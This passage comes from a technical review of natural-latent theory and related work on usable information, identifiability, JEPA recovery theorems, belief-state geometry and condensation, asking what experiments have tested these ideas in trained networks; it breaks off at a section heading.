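Another option is to change what she measures. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of models $\mathcal{V}$, such as linear probes or neural networks of a certain size. The uncertainty $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest expected log loss that any model in the class can achieve when it predicts $Y$ from $X$. The usable information is the improvement over predicting without $X$:

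$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

If the class contains every possible model, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a limited class, an encrypted message contains almost no usable information about its subject, although the decrypted text contains plenty. So unlike mutual information, usable information depends on how a network encodes a concept.

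Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that if the class of models isn't too complex and its losses are bounded, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. *Data Checklist* (2024) and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) use a conditional version, which measures how much one variable improves prediction when the model already has another. To measure mediation, a researcher would train one model to predict the second passage from $\Lambda$ and another to predict it from both $\Lambda$ and the first passage. The difference in their losses is the usable mediation error.

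However, the mediator theorem fails for usable information. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are strings that two different one-way permutations turn into the same random 256-bit string, $\Lambda'$. A model that can run the permutations forwards can compute $\Lambda'$ from either observable, so $\Lambda'$ is redundant. But a network that sees $X_1$ can't use it to predict $X_2$, because it would have to run the second permutation backwards. A constant therefore has almost no usable mediation error, yet it doesn't determine $\Lambda'$. (This example is not from Xu and colleagues, but they discuss one-way functions to show that usable information can be large in one direction and small in the other.)

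The researcher can restore the theorem by asking whether $X_1$ provides usable information about $\Lambda'$, rather than about all of $X_2$. If $X_1$ determines $\Lambda'$ but adds nothing to what a model can learn about $\Lambda'$ from $\Lambda$, then $\Lambda$ must already determine $\Lambda'$.

### Coarser views, and ordinary probing

The same idea works with ordinary mutual information. She can replace each passage with a summary that has only a few values, such as its main topic. The mediator theorem applies to the summaries as long as each still reveals the concept. Any latent that mediates between the passages also mediates between the summaries, so mediating between the summaries is a weaker requirement. She can measure it by counting.

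*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula by which about a million samples are enough to estimate the mutual information between two four-valued summaries to within 0.1 bits, at 95% confidence and for any distribution. If each summary has 16 values, the formula gives about 20 million. These are worst-case figures, and each value of the latent requires that many samples.

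If she makes the summaries coarser still, each becomes a guess about the concept itself, and she might as well train a probe to predict the concept directly from the activations. The mediator theorem's conclusion is that $H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)$ is small, which a probe can certify by the same simple method used for redundancy. So for a concept that people can label, the conclusion is much easier to check than the assumption that $\Lambda$ mediates. The theorem would be more useful for concepts that nobody has labelled, or for a guarantee about networks that nobody has examined yet, but in those cases she can't use a probe for the concept instead.

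### What error should count as a pass?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems hold for errors of any size, so the researcher has to choose a threshold. For a yes-or-no concept, she can derive it from the mistake rate she will accept. If $h$ bits of uncertainty about the concept remain, the best guess is wrong at most $h/2$ of the time. To translate a concept with at most 5% mistakes, she needs the mediation error and the two redundancy errors to add up to no more than 0.1 bits. In the example of Carol's coin, Wentworth and Lorell get a bound of 0.12 bits, so the mistake rate is at most 6%.

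A million documents are enough to measure redundancy to within 0.016 bits, which is precise enough. Measurements of mediation between full passages are far too imprecise, because the estimates for shuffled texts were off by about 2.5 bits, when the total allowance is about 0.1 bits.

A threshold of 0.1 bits would also be too strict for a single latent to satisfy both conditions when the observables are closely correlated Gaussians, because at least one error is always about 0.2 bits or more. She can avoid this problem when she translates a concept, because the redundant latent and the mediator can be different variables.

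The researcher could instead set a relative threshold, such as explaining 95% of the information the observables share. But many estimators have a ceiling. Estimates from InfoNCE, one of the most widely used, can't exceed 7 bits with batches of 128 examples. Suppose two passages share 120 bits and a latent explains all but 5 of them, or 96%. With a 7-bit ceiling, the estimate would at best fall from 7 bits to 5, a drop of only 29%, and she would reject a mediator that meets her threshold.

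## What has been tried on trained networks?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of mediation and redundancy in an ordinary trained network. In 2022 Wentworth ran informal checks on small image networks, using an earlier version of his theory. He and Lorell later spent several months working on an image editor built around natural latents, but it did not work well. Researchers in multi-view learning have had more success training networks to extract what two observables share. But those networks find the shared latent because the training objective rewards it, so their success is not evidence that networks trained without such an objective would find it.

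### Wentworth's checks on handwritten digits

The 2022 experiments tested Wentworth's earlier idea that an abstraction is information that survives over long distances. They used networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits.

An attempt with a classifier told him little, because a handful of misclassified or barely correct images dominated the results. He had more luck with a generator, a network that turns a short input vector $z$ into an image. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be two patches of the image that don't touch. For a small change $\delta$ in the input,

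$$g_1(z+\delta)\approx g_1(z)+J_1\delta,\qquad g_2(z+\delta)\approx g_2(z)+J_2\delta,$$

where the matrices $J_1$ and $J_2$ record how sensitive each pixel is to each input. Wentworth expected both patches to depend strongly on the same few directions of $\delta$, and otherwise to depend on different ones. He reported that this was "basically correct". He also found that when two separately trained generators produced nearly the same image, they roughly agreed on the ways in which that image could easily change.

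If $\delta$ is Gaussian noise and the remaining directions are orthogonal, the patches are independent given the shift along the shared directions, so mediation holds. If each patch also reveals that shift, the shift is a natural latent. However, this latent only covers small variations of a single image. The difference between a 3 and a 7 is larger, so the experiment didn't test whether the digit itself is a natural latent.

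A generator can also pass this test too easily. If it has ten inputs, a patch of 49 pixels will usually reveal all ten, even when the weights are random. The whole input vector is then a natural latent over any two such patches. So the result is informative only if the shared directions were far fewer than the inputs, and Wentworth gave no numbers. He called the work "rough heuristic testing", and he had not written it up when Jenner, Lang and Chan published their critique in March 2023. (He and Jeffery Andrade also tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules update a grid of cells, without success.)

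### Two proposals for the same digits

In the appendix to their critique, Jenner and colleagues suggested two more experiments on MNIST. Wentworth liked them, but nobody seems to have published results from either.

One experiment searches for the smallest mediator:

1. Train a model that assigns a probability to every image, then freeze it.
2. Start with a latent that is a complete copy of the image, which mediates trivially between the 784 pixels.
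3. Train the latent to carry as little information as possible, with a penalty if any pixel still shares information with the others once the latent is known.

At best, the latent would contain only the digit's identity, about 3.3 bits. Jenner and colleagues thought it would more likely contain both the digit and the handwriting style, since half of a 6 shows the style of the other half. They also proposed a version using images of only one digit, in which the latent should contain only the style.

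The other experiment tested redundancy by resampling. The researcher redrew each pixel from its distribution given all the others, went over the image many times, and looked at what remained, hoping for an idealized digit with the same value and style as the original.

Jenner and colleagues saw several problems. Optimizing 784 mutual information terms might be intractable. The model of the images would give high probability to some pictures that look nothing like digits, so its redundancies might differ from those of real handwriting. The latent might also hold the right information in an unreadable form, which would be hard to distinguish from failure.

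Two other difficulties seem more basic. Whether a pixel at the edge of a stroke is dark depends mostly on its neighbours, so a latent that makes all 784 pixels independent has to record the outline of every stroke. Two distant patches would be better observables. Resampling has the opposite problem of eventually erasing everything. If the model gives every image a nonzero probability, redrawing pixels one at a time will sooner or later turn any 6 into a 7, and in the limit the image is independent of the one it started from. The digit may last a very long time first, so the result depends on when the researcher stops. Elsewhere in the appendix, Jenner and colleagues suggest looking for plateaus, where the surviving information stays level for many steps, and that might help here.

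A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, proposed a similar experiment that could use the Ising model. Physicists know which latents to expect in that model, so a wrong answer would be easy to recognize.

### The image editor

After defining natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell went straight to building a product. *The Plan − 2024 Update* describes how they spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 on an editor that would change natural latents inside a standard image generator. They hoped these latents would match human concepts well enough for a user to move one person's head, for example. At each step they tried the "easiest and hackiest thing", expecting useful feedback even if it failed. It failed, and they got very little feedback. They now consider the project a major mistake.

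Wentworth later said the editor worked about as well as the 2022 generator experiment, but that they had held the editor to a much higher standard. In 2022 he had been satisfied if anything in the image moved in a natural way.

This is weak evidence against the theory. The generator might have contained no suitable latents, or it might have contained some that a quick method missed. Measurements of the mediation and redundancy errors could have helped distinguish these cases, but the update gives none.

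Wentworth and Lorell prefer image generators to language models because they want to understand patterns in the physical world, and they regard text as far removed from it. Some commenters disagreed, and one argued that text is much cleaner than pixels and closer to the concepts people use. Unlike many image generators, language models also give exact probabilities, which help with testing mediation.

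By the time of *The Plan − 2025 Update*, the pair had shifted their main focus from natural latents to finding the next piece of theory.

### Networks trained to find what two views share

Multi-view learning is learning from several recordings of the same thing, such as sound and video. Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan introduced a related method, correlation explanation, in 2014. It searches for latents that remove as much of the dependence among many variables as possible, so it aims at mediation.

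Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, started from redundancy instead. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few noisy latents and learns to rebuild the input from them. Theirs receives two images and has separate latents for what the images share and what is private to each. The training loss includes:

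- an error for rebuilding either image badly;
- a penalty if the shared latents computed from one image differ from those computed from the other, which enforces the stochastic form of redundancy;
- a charge for storing information, which is 100 times higher in the private latents, so that the network stores whatever it can in the shared ones.

They tested it on pairs of pictures of simple 3D shapes. Both pictures in a pair showed the same shape at the same size and viewing angle, but the colours of the floor, wall and object varied independently.

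| Factor | Bits available | Found in shared latents | Found in private latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing angle | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.19 |
| Size | 3.00 | 2.73 | 0.19 |
| Shape | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.37 |
| Each of the three colours | 3.32 | 0 | 3.31 |

These figures are enough to bound the mediation error, although the paper doesn't do so. The two pictures have only the three factors in common, so the error is the uncertainty about those factors that remains once the shared latents are known. This uncertainty is at most about 0.37 bits out of 8.9.

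The network's built-in estimate of the shared information was far less accurate, at 15.0 bits. Kleinman and colleagues warn that this estimate can be above or below the true value. The estimate is an upper limit on the information the shared latents carry, so about six bits of that information could be about something other than the shared factors.

Each pair of pictures is built to have an exact natural latent, which noisy data almost never has. The experiment therefore shows that a network can recover an exact natural latent when one exists and the training loss favours it.

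A second experiment by Kleinman and colleagues is slightly more informative about ordinary training because it used contrastive learning, a popular method that rewards a network for producing matching outputs for paired images. They paired different images of the same digit, each rotated by a random angle. The trained network kept information about the digit but no usable information about the rotation. So at least one standard method can favour what two observables share over what is private to one of them. But the method again rewards agreement between the two images, and a language model has no such objective.

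They also measured the shared information between frames of short synthetic videos. It generally fell as the gap between frames grew but rose at the last frame, possibly because many of the moving figures had returned close to where they started. The results give only the total, so they don't show whether features drop out one at a time, weakest first, as the Gaussian formulas predict.

### Later work

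Searches of the arXiv preprint server for papers from 2025 and 2026, and of the wider web, found related work but no test of the two conditions in a trained network. No post title on LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, which lists posts up to September 2025, refers to such a test. The Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, lists eight outputs under natural abstractions. Judging by their titles, all are theory or work on similarity between representations. A test may exist that is unpublished or goes by another name.

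Some related work comes close to the mathematics. *Incomplete Multiview Learning via Wyner Common Information* (2025) looks for the latent that carries the least information while keeping the mediation error below a chosen limit for every split of the views into two groups. With two views, the sum rule makes this a good way to find an approximate natural latent too. Exact solutions are impractical for large problems because computing Wyner's common information is NP-hard, as shown in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026). As with the shapes, though, the method builds a new latent from data rather than examining the latents of an existing network.

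The closest result for existing networks concerns only redundancy. *Diffused redundancy in pretrained representations* found that a large enough random group of units from a layer can do nearly as well on a task as the whole layer. If the two observables are such groups, each nearly determines the task's answer, so the answer is approximately redundant. This is encouraging for using random blocks of units as observables, because it suggests networks often spread information much more widely than over ten units in 4,096.

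The same paper also found that the effect persisted in networks whose training discouraged correlated units and weakened considerably in narrower layers, so it may be inevitable once a layer is wide enough. If so, we learn little about how a network uses a concept by finding that the concept is redundant across units. The experiments compared groups of units with the whole layer by task performance and by how similar their representations were. They didn't measure what two groups still share once the answer to the task is known, so they didn't test mediation.

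*Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on robot control, estimated the redundancy of five sets of demonstrations in three ways. The estimates differed in size but ranked the sets in the same order. If the same holds for activations, researchers could rank candidate latents by redundancy without trusting the absolute figures. However, the paper measured redundancy in the training data, not in a latent inside the network.

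Other papers use similar words for different quantities. The "redundancy index" in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix* (2025) measures how much the dimensions of a layer depend on one another. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) examines whether learned features separate concepts that often occur together in text, which concerns independence between latents rather than between observables.

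### Why similar networks are not a test

Wentworth and Lorell cite three kinds of evidence that networks converge on shared concepts: sparse autoencoders, which extract features that people can interpret; model merging, which combines the weights of different networks; and a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which argues that different networks represent the same data in increasingly similar ways. None of this evidence tests mediation or redundancy. Both conditions concern how a latent relates to two observables, and networks can be compared without dividing the data into observables. For example, two networks that each stored an exact copy of every picture would be extremely similar, but the copy generally wouldn't be a natural latent over the picture's two halves, because neither half determines the other. Two networks could also encode the same natural latent in differently scrambled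 forms and look dissimilar. Merging is even weaker evidence, because the cited source is about combining fine-tuned language models, which usually start from the same weights.

The evidence for convergence has also become more mixed. *SharedSAE* (2026) fits a single dictionary of features to four language models, and some features activate most strongly on the same passages in all four. But *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found that language models whose predictions all correlate well with human behaviour have very different internal representations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, so a high score doesn't show that a network has learned a concept.

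### Too few experiments, or too early for them?

Wentworth announced a project to test his hypothesis in April 2021. Almost two years later, Jenner and colleagues were worried that no major test had appeared, since testing was the original reason for developing the theory. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether networks converge, and were unsure whether the theory was much closer to a major test than when the project began.

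Wentworth replied that experimenters often don't measure what they think they are measuring. He said he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was easy for others to assess. Without the details he had yet to work out, it was hard to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. He ran experiments when he expected to learn something from them, and didn't want to spend time building a case that would satisfy academics.

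Later events partly support him. Random networks can match some interpretability scores, so those scores showed less than they seemed to. A large test of the 2022 definition would also have given little evidence about natural latents, which came later.

His reply is less convincing now, because the two conditions have had precise definitions for about three years and anyone can calculate the errors exactly for some simple data. Training a small network on data with a known natural latent would be an easy way to test whether training finds it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses roughly this kind of data, but studies the form of the representation rather than the two conditions. The image editor was built without first running such a test, which may be why its failure was so uninformative.

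Wentworth wrote in 2022 that if theory advances faster than expected and practice more slowly, this may be a sign that the theory is losing touch with reality, though he thought the difference was still too small to worry about. When a commenter raised this again after the 2024 update, he said he tended to worry more that findings about today's networks would not apply to future ones.

When asked how to find natural latents in Llama, a family of language models, one of the theory's developers expected researchers to find a candidate signal by any method, then check whether it satisfied the two conditions over some choice of variables. The developer called it "a big open question" whether that check would rely on statistics from many inputs or on an analysis of the network's mechanism.

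## Which existing theorems do connect latents to learned representations?

Identifiability theory comes closest to connecting latents to learned representations. It proves that if the data meet strong assumptions, a network that minimizes certain training objectives must recover the true latents up to a simple transformation. Research on belief states predicts the geometry of a language model's activations, and linear probes find it, but no theorem shows that training must produce it. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation organizes many latents over many variables but does not address training. Most of the latents in these results are not natural latents.

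### Why data alone don't reveal the latents

Suppose an unknown process turns latents $z$ into data $x = g(z)$, as a camera turns an object's position and colour into pixels. Even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a network trained only on $x$ can't in general recover $z$.

For example, suppose position and colour are independent latents, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud. Each point can be rotated about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, such as a quarter turn at distance 0.7 and a half turn at distance 1. Each ring of the cloud lands on itself, so the cloud looks the same, but each new coordinate mixes position and colour. A model that uses the rotated latents, and undoes the rotation before applying $g$, generates the same data as the true model.

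*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) cites a general impossibility result of this kind from 1999. This is Quine's problem again, since the two models make the same predictions with different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell respond by looking for latents that translate into any model with the same predictions. Identifiability theorists instead add information or assumptions until only one set of latents fits.

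An auxiliary variable, such as a label on each picture, is one source of extra information. Suppose the latents are Gaussian within each class, and night-time pictures have a different average brightness from daytime ones. The twist preserves a cloud centred on the origin but bends an off-centre one, so it can't keep both classes Gaussian. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves that enough diversity across classes identifies hidden concepts without assuming anything about the model's form. If the classes aren't diverse enough to identify every concept, comparing particular classes can still identify some of them.

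Matthes and colleagues restrict the process $g$. In their simplest condition, each factor controls its own set of pixels, like separate objects in a scene. A learned model that obeys the same restriction recovers the factors, up to their order and an invertible change within each, provided that no factor splits into smaller parts with separate pixels and some technical conditions hold. Weaker versions of the restriction allow for shadows and partial occlusion. The result holds even if the objects' positions are correlated, because the conditions don't involve probabilities, whereas natural latents are defined entirely by them.

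### A theorem about paired views

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a network trained to predict the embedding (activation vector) of one view, such as a video frame, from the embedding of another. In principle, pairs help because the twisted coordinates change more between frames than the true ones do. In the twisted coordinates, a small movement towards or away from the centre also rotates the point.

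Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, turned this idea into a theorem about LeJEPA, a recent version of the method. They assume that the latents are independent standard Gaussians, and that each changes between views by

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and the correlation $\rho$ is the same for every latent. Let $h(z)$ be the embedding that the network computes from the data, written as a function of the true latents. The idealized training objective is

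$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}\big[\|h(z')-h(z)\|^2\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad h(z)\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

The first part rewards similar embeddings for paired views. The constraint stops the network from giving every input the same embedding.

The proof splits each coordinate of $h$ into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The correlation between the two views is $\rho^d$ for the part of degree $d$. At $\rho = 0.9$, it is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. Any nonlinear part therefore makes paired embeddings less alike, so a network reaches the objective's minimum only when $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

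Natural latents lack this guarantee about encoding. It explains why a linear probe should work, whereas any of the scrambled codes for temperature would satisfy Wentworth and Lorell's theorems. It also implies that two networks at the minimum differ only by a rotation or reflection. *Social-JEPA* (2026) offers a weaker argument for linear agreement. If prediction error is zero, applying an invertible linear map to the embeddings and changing the predictor to match keeps the loss at zero. But an invertible nonlinear map does too if the predictor is flexible enough, so the argument shows that networks can differ linearly but doesn't rule out nonlinear differences.

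Near-optimal solutions are covered too. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds its minimum, let $\varepsilon$ be the distance of the embedding's covariance from the identity matrix, and let $D = \delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. For some rotation or reflection $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h(z)-Qz\|^2\big]\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2.$$

So two networks that both come close to the minimum must have similar latents, up to a rotation or reflection. Wentworth and Lorell's counterexample rules out a comparable general result for agents whose predictions are merely close in KL divergence. But this bound also loosens as the number of latents grows, because of the squared term. If each latent adds 0.01 to $D$ and $\varepsilon$ is zero, the bound allows an error of 1% of the variance for one latent and 11% for 1,024 of them.

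### What happened in the experiments

Klindt and colleagues scrambled up to 1,024 Gaussian latents with a nonlinear function and trained a network capable of undoing it. They measured recovery with $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear function explains. With 1,024 latents, LeJEPA's method of enforcing the constraint reached an $R^2$ of 0.9996. A simpler method, which controls only the variances and covariances, did equally well. InfoNCE, a contrastive method, reached 0.72 with its settings held fixed, slightly below the 0.76 that linear regression reached on the scrambled data.

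They also tested pictures of a robot arm with two joints. $R^2$ reached 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from the assumed Gaussian process, but when the pairs came from recordings of the robot carrying out a task, the joint angles never explained more than half of the variance in the embedding. The recorded motion broke several assumptions, since the angles weren't Gaussian, the two joints moved at different rates, and the angles wrapped around at the joint limits.

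In the best of those recordings, a linear probe still predicted the two angles from the embedding with $R^2$ values of 0.80 and 0.78. A researcher who ran only the probe might conclude that the network had roughly recovered the state of the arm, although a linear function of that state explained only half of the embedding's variance.

The Gaussian assumption is hard to relax with this objective. Klindt and colleagues proved that, among worlds with independent latents, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, only Gaussian latents guarantee linear recovery. With a different objective, *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) obtains recovery up to a linear map and a shift by assuming Gaussian prediction errors, without restricting the distribution of the latents. For rotations and joint angles, which lie on circles and spheres, *Beyond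 Gaussian Worlds* (2026) found that the Gaussian is no longer special and that the embedding should match the geometry of the latents.

The theorem also requires the embedding to have exactly as many dimensions as there are latents. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that practical embeddings have far more, and that recovery in that case is an open question. The theorem describes the best possible solution, but doesn't cover how many examples a network needs or whether training reaches that solution.

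Researchers also cannot check from the data alone that the latents are Gaussian. In simulations, Klindt and colleagues found that the training loss predicted recovery of the latents well, so it could serve as a convenient test, but only where the other assumptions hold.

### Are the recovered latents natural?

The latents in these theorems are mostly not natural latents. If the two views are the observables and the first view's latents $z$ are the candidate, then $z$ must be a function of the first view to be recoverable. The first view is also a function of $z$, so $z$ carries the same information as $X_1$. It therefore mediates exactly between the views and is determined by the first, but the second view gives only a noisy estimate of it.

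No other latent does very well either. By the Gaussian tradeoff, 1,024 latents with $\rho = 0.99$ leave at least one error of about 210 bits, although that is only 7% of the information the two views share. The theorem succeeds because the linear features of $z$ are the most stable between views, and stability is different from redundancy.

An older family of results is closer to natural latents. These results assume that the latents split into content, which is identical in both views, and style, which can change. According to *SplitJEPA* (2026), they recover the content up to an invertible map, the same sense in which two natural latents are equivalent. If the two styles are independent given the content, the content is an exact natural latent. So a learning theorem exists for some exact natural latents, of the kind that the Gács–Körner autoencoder found in pictures of shapes. Noise in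 the shared content would break the assumption that it is identical in both views.

*SplitJEPA* tries to separate the shared block from the varying one. It first uses prediction to reduce the ambiguity to a rotation or reflection, then uses differences between kinds of pairs to find which part of the rotated space is shared. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each latent individually, up to order and sign. Recovering individual latents matters for interpretability because a rotation can spread position over every coordinate of the embedding. Someone with labelled examples could still find the right direction with a probe, but someone looking for unknown concepts wouldn't know which directions to examine.

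### Belief states in language models

The LeJEPA theorem doesn't cover next-token prediction, which is how most language models learn. Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, suggests what the activations of these models should contain.

Suppose a hidden machine repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random bit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. These probabilities over the machine's hidden states are the belief state. *Transformers learn factored representations* explains that the probability of any continuation is a linear function of the belief state and depends on the past only through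 that state.

A network that predicts each token as well as possible has to track more than the next token, because a distinction that doesn't affect the next token may affect later ones. Someone who knows the machine that generates the tokens can calculate all its belief states and plot them as points. The hypothesis is that a linear map will recover the same arrangement from the network's activations.

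Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on tokens generated by machines with three to five hidden states. For one machine, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final layer reproduced it. When they shuffled the pairing of inputs and belief states, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

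A second machine emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. After the first bit of a cycle, for example, the next token is a coin toss whatever that bit was, but the bit affects the token after that. A network that tracked only next-token probabilities would treat these states as the same. Shai and colleagues compared distances between belief states in the network with the distances the theory predicts, and found an $R^2$ of 0.95. The $R^2$ for distances between next-token predictions was 0.31. The whole arrangement was present in all the layers together but not in any single layer.

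Computational mechanics explains why information about belief states is present in the network, but not why it is represented linearly. A hand-built transformer solves the XOR task perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so the linear form is an empirical result of training. The theory makes a definite prediction that could have failed, but it has no theorem about learning.

### Half of a natural latent, and sometimes all of one

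Let $X_1$ be the tokens so far and $X_2$ the tokens to come. The belief state mediates exactly between them, and $X_1$ determines it. By the mediator theorem, any deterministic natural latent over $X_1$ and $X_2$ must be a function of the belief state. But the belief state is usually not a natural latent, because $X_2$ doesn't determine it. In the fractal case, the belief state can take ever more values as the text grows, and $X_2$ gives some information about the hidden state but doesn't determine exactly what an observer believed about it.

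The XOR machine is an exception, although Shai and colleagues don't discuss it in these terms. After a long enough past, the observer knows the position in the cycle and any earlier bit that still matters. A long future reveals the same information, because only one way of dividing it into threes makes every third bit the XOR of the two before it. Once the position is known, a first bit that fell in the past can be recovered from the second bit and the XOR. The hidden state is therefore an exact natural latent, with an entropy of 2.25 bits, and a network learned to represent it through ordinary next-token training. This is a small piece of evidence for the theory. It covers only five of the 36 belief states, because in the other 31 the observer is still working out the position.

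### From toy networks to real ones

Two years later, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models that had not been trained on such machines. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters from one of 40 machines, such as "F Q V F Q", and trained linear probes to predict the belief state from activations in the last quarter of the sequence. In the best layer, the $R^2$ ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across machines and models.

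They also changed the activations directly. When they replaced the belief state with a different one, the model's predictions shifted towards those the new state implies. A randomly chosen belief state did not produce that shift.

The evidence is good but has gaps. Balcells and colleagues selected low-entropy machines that the models could predict well. Probes also scored surprisingly high on sequences with little or no memory, so part of the $R^2$ may come from how easily a probe can read recent letters. Because a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, those probabilities may account for the effect of the interventions.

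Scale is a bigger problem because, as Shai and colleagues pointed out, a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than an activation has. The belief state may be compressible if the hidden state consists of independent parts. For example, twenty yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 joint states, but if they are independent given the text, 20 probabilities are enough. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proved a version of this for two interacting agents. If the beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent, so a network can store them separately without losing information. The paper also found separate linear representations of this kind in transformers.

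For real text, nobody knows the hidden machine or its parts, so researchers can't calculate the belief states they would need to look for. The method tests whether a network has learned a structure that researchers already know.

### Condensation

Eisenstat's condensation (2025) addresses the problem of many variables. It gives each latent a scope, the set of observables it helps explain, and requires that each observable can be reconstructed from the latents whose scope includes it. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares the latents to notebooks tagged with questions. A clerk who receives several questions at once must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, so a good library is organized to keep that pile small.

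The size of the pile for a set of observables $J$ is the conditioned score. It can't be smaller than the information in the observables themselves:

$$\sum_{A\,\cap\, J\,\neq\,\varnothing} H(\Lambda_A\mid \Lambda_B,\ B\supsetneq A)\;\ge\; H(X_J).$$

Here $\Lambda_A$ is the latent with scope $A$. The conditioning is there because a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always has the more general ones too. A condensation is perfect if the two sides are equal for every $J$.

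Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a simple example. A coin toss sets the topic to animals or tools, and each of three words is then picked from two words on that topic. If the words are stored separately, a question about the first two takes 4 bits because the topic is stored twice, although the two words together contain only 3 bits. Storing the topic once, with all three words as its scope, gives a perfect score on every question.

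In a perfect condensation, each observable within a latent's scope determines that latent. Eisenstat proved that if two people have perfect condensations of the same observables, then for any scope, one person's latent is a function of the other person's latent for that scope and the other person's broader latents. The theorem therefore guarantees translation between whole systems of concepts. In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026), Jeremy Gillen and Daniel C show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case. Any natural latent yields a condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, a good condensation yields a natural latent over any subset of the observables, but only with weak redundancy unless the subset has almost no finer structure.

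Scopes solve the problem in Karakasis and Saad's example of three observables, where each pair shares a different variable and no variable is in all three. A perfect condensation records each variable once, with the two observables that contain it as its scope. Scopes can also separate concepts that a single natural latent would combine, such as a dog's breed and the weather, if some photographs share one but not the other.

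Noise is as much of a problem as before. With two observables, a perfect condensation contains an exact natural latent, so the coin with 1% noise has no perfect condensation. Some data have none even without noise. One example is two random bits and their XOR, treated as three observables. Any two of them are independent, so any latent recoverable from both must be constant. Yet the third bit depends on the other two, and no separate set of notebooks can record that dependence without waste. The same tokens gave an exact natural latent when the observables were a long past and a long future.

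### How far does condensation reach?

For data like rolls of a die, where one observation isn't enough to recover the latent, Eisenstat has proposed almost perfect condensation, which only requires that a latent be recoverable from any sufficiently large part of its scope. This resembles the intermediate form of redundancy that Wentworth and Lorell wanted for dogs and atoms. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes an example with many dice, in which each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice and the biases are the latents. If the scopes are different enough, the latents of two such condensations should match one to one. If not, a small set of latents in one still determines each latent in the other.

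*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that a low conditioned score implies both the recovery condition and a form of mediation. Researchers could then calculate a single quantity instead of running two separate tests.

Eisenstat acknowledges several cases that the theory doesn't yet cover. A tree and its branches are hard to separate, because recognising the tree's shape requires seeing some of the branches. He expects that the colours at different points of a visual scene often won't have an almost perfect condensation. The Ising model near its critical point and a simple random walk raise similar problems. Condensation also takes the observables as given. Kirchner notes that they could be token positions, grammatical units or sections of a document, and that each choice leads to different concepts. The theory therefore doesn't determine which variables to use in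 a network.

Condensation theory also does not cover training. Eisenstat's paper contains no algorithm for finding a good condensation, and Demski notes that the theory does not account for how much computation is needed. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that a network that minimizes its loss will organise its activations into notebooks.

Kirchner nevertheless calculated the score for features from trained networks. He gave each feature a scope by checking which token positions it shared information with. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder closed 86% of the gap between separate storage and the best possible score. With GPT-2 features on the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder scored better than principal component analysis (a standard way of finding the directions of greatest variation), which scored better than random directions.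 The autoencoder's top feature detected "once upon a time there was a". When the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier, principal component analysis scored better, because the autoencoder used its few features on individual words. On random passages from the web, nothing did noticeably better than storing each token separately.

This comes closer than the work on natural latents has to measuring mediation and redundancy in a trained network. But the score ranks methods of extracting features, and Kirchner reports it relative to separate storage, so it doesn't give the two errors for any one latent. The number of possible scopes also doubles with every token, reaching about $10^{15}$ at 50 tokens. Kirchner suggests testing the agreement theorem by training two sparse autoencoders from different random seeds and checking whether their best features match, but he hasn't done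 this.

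## What must be shown before the theory can guide work on real models?

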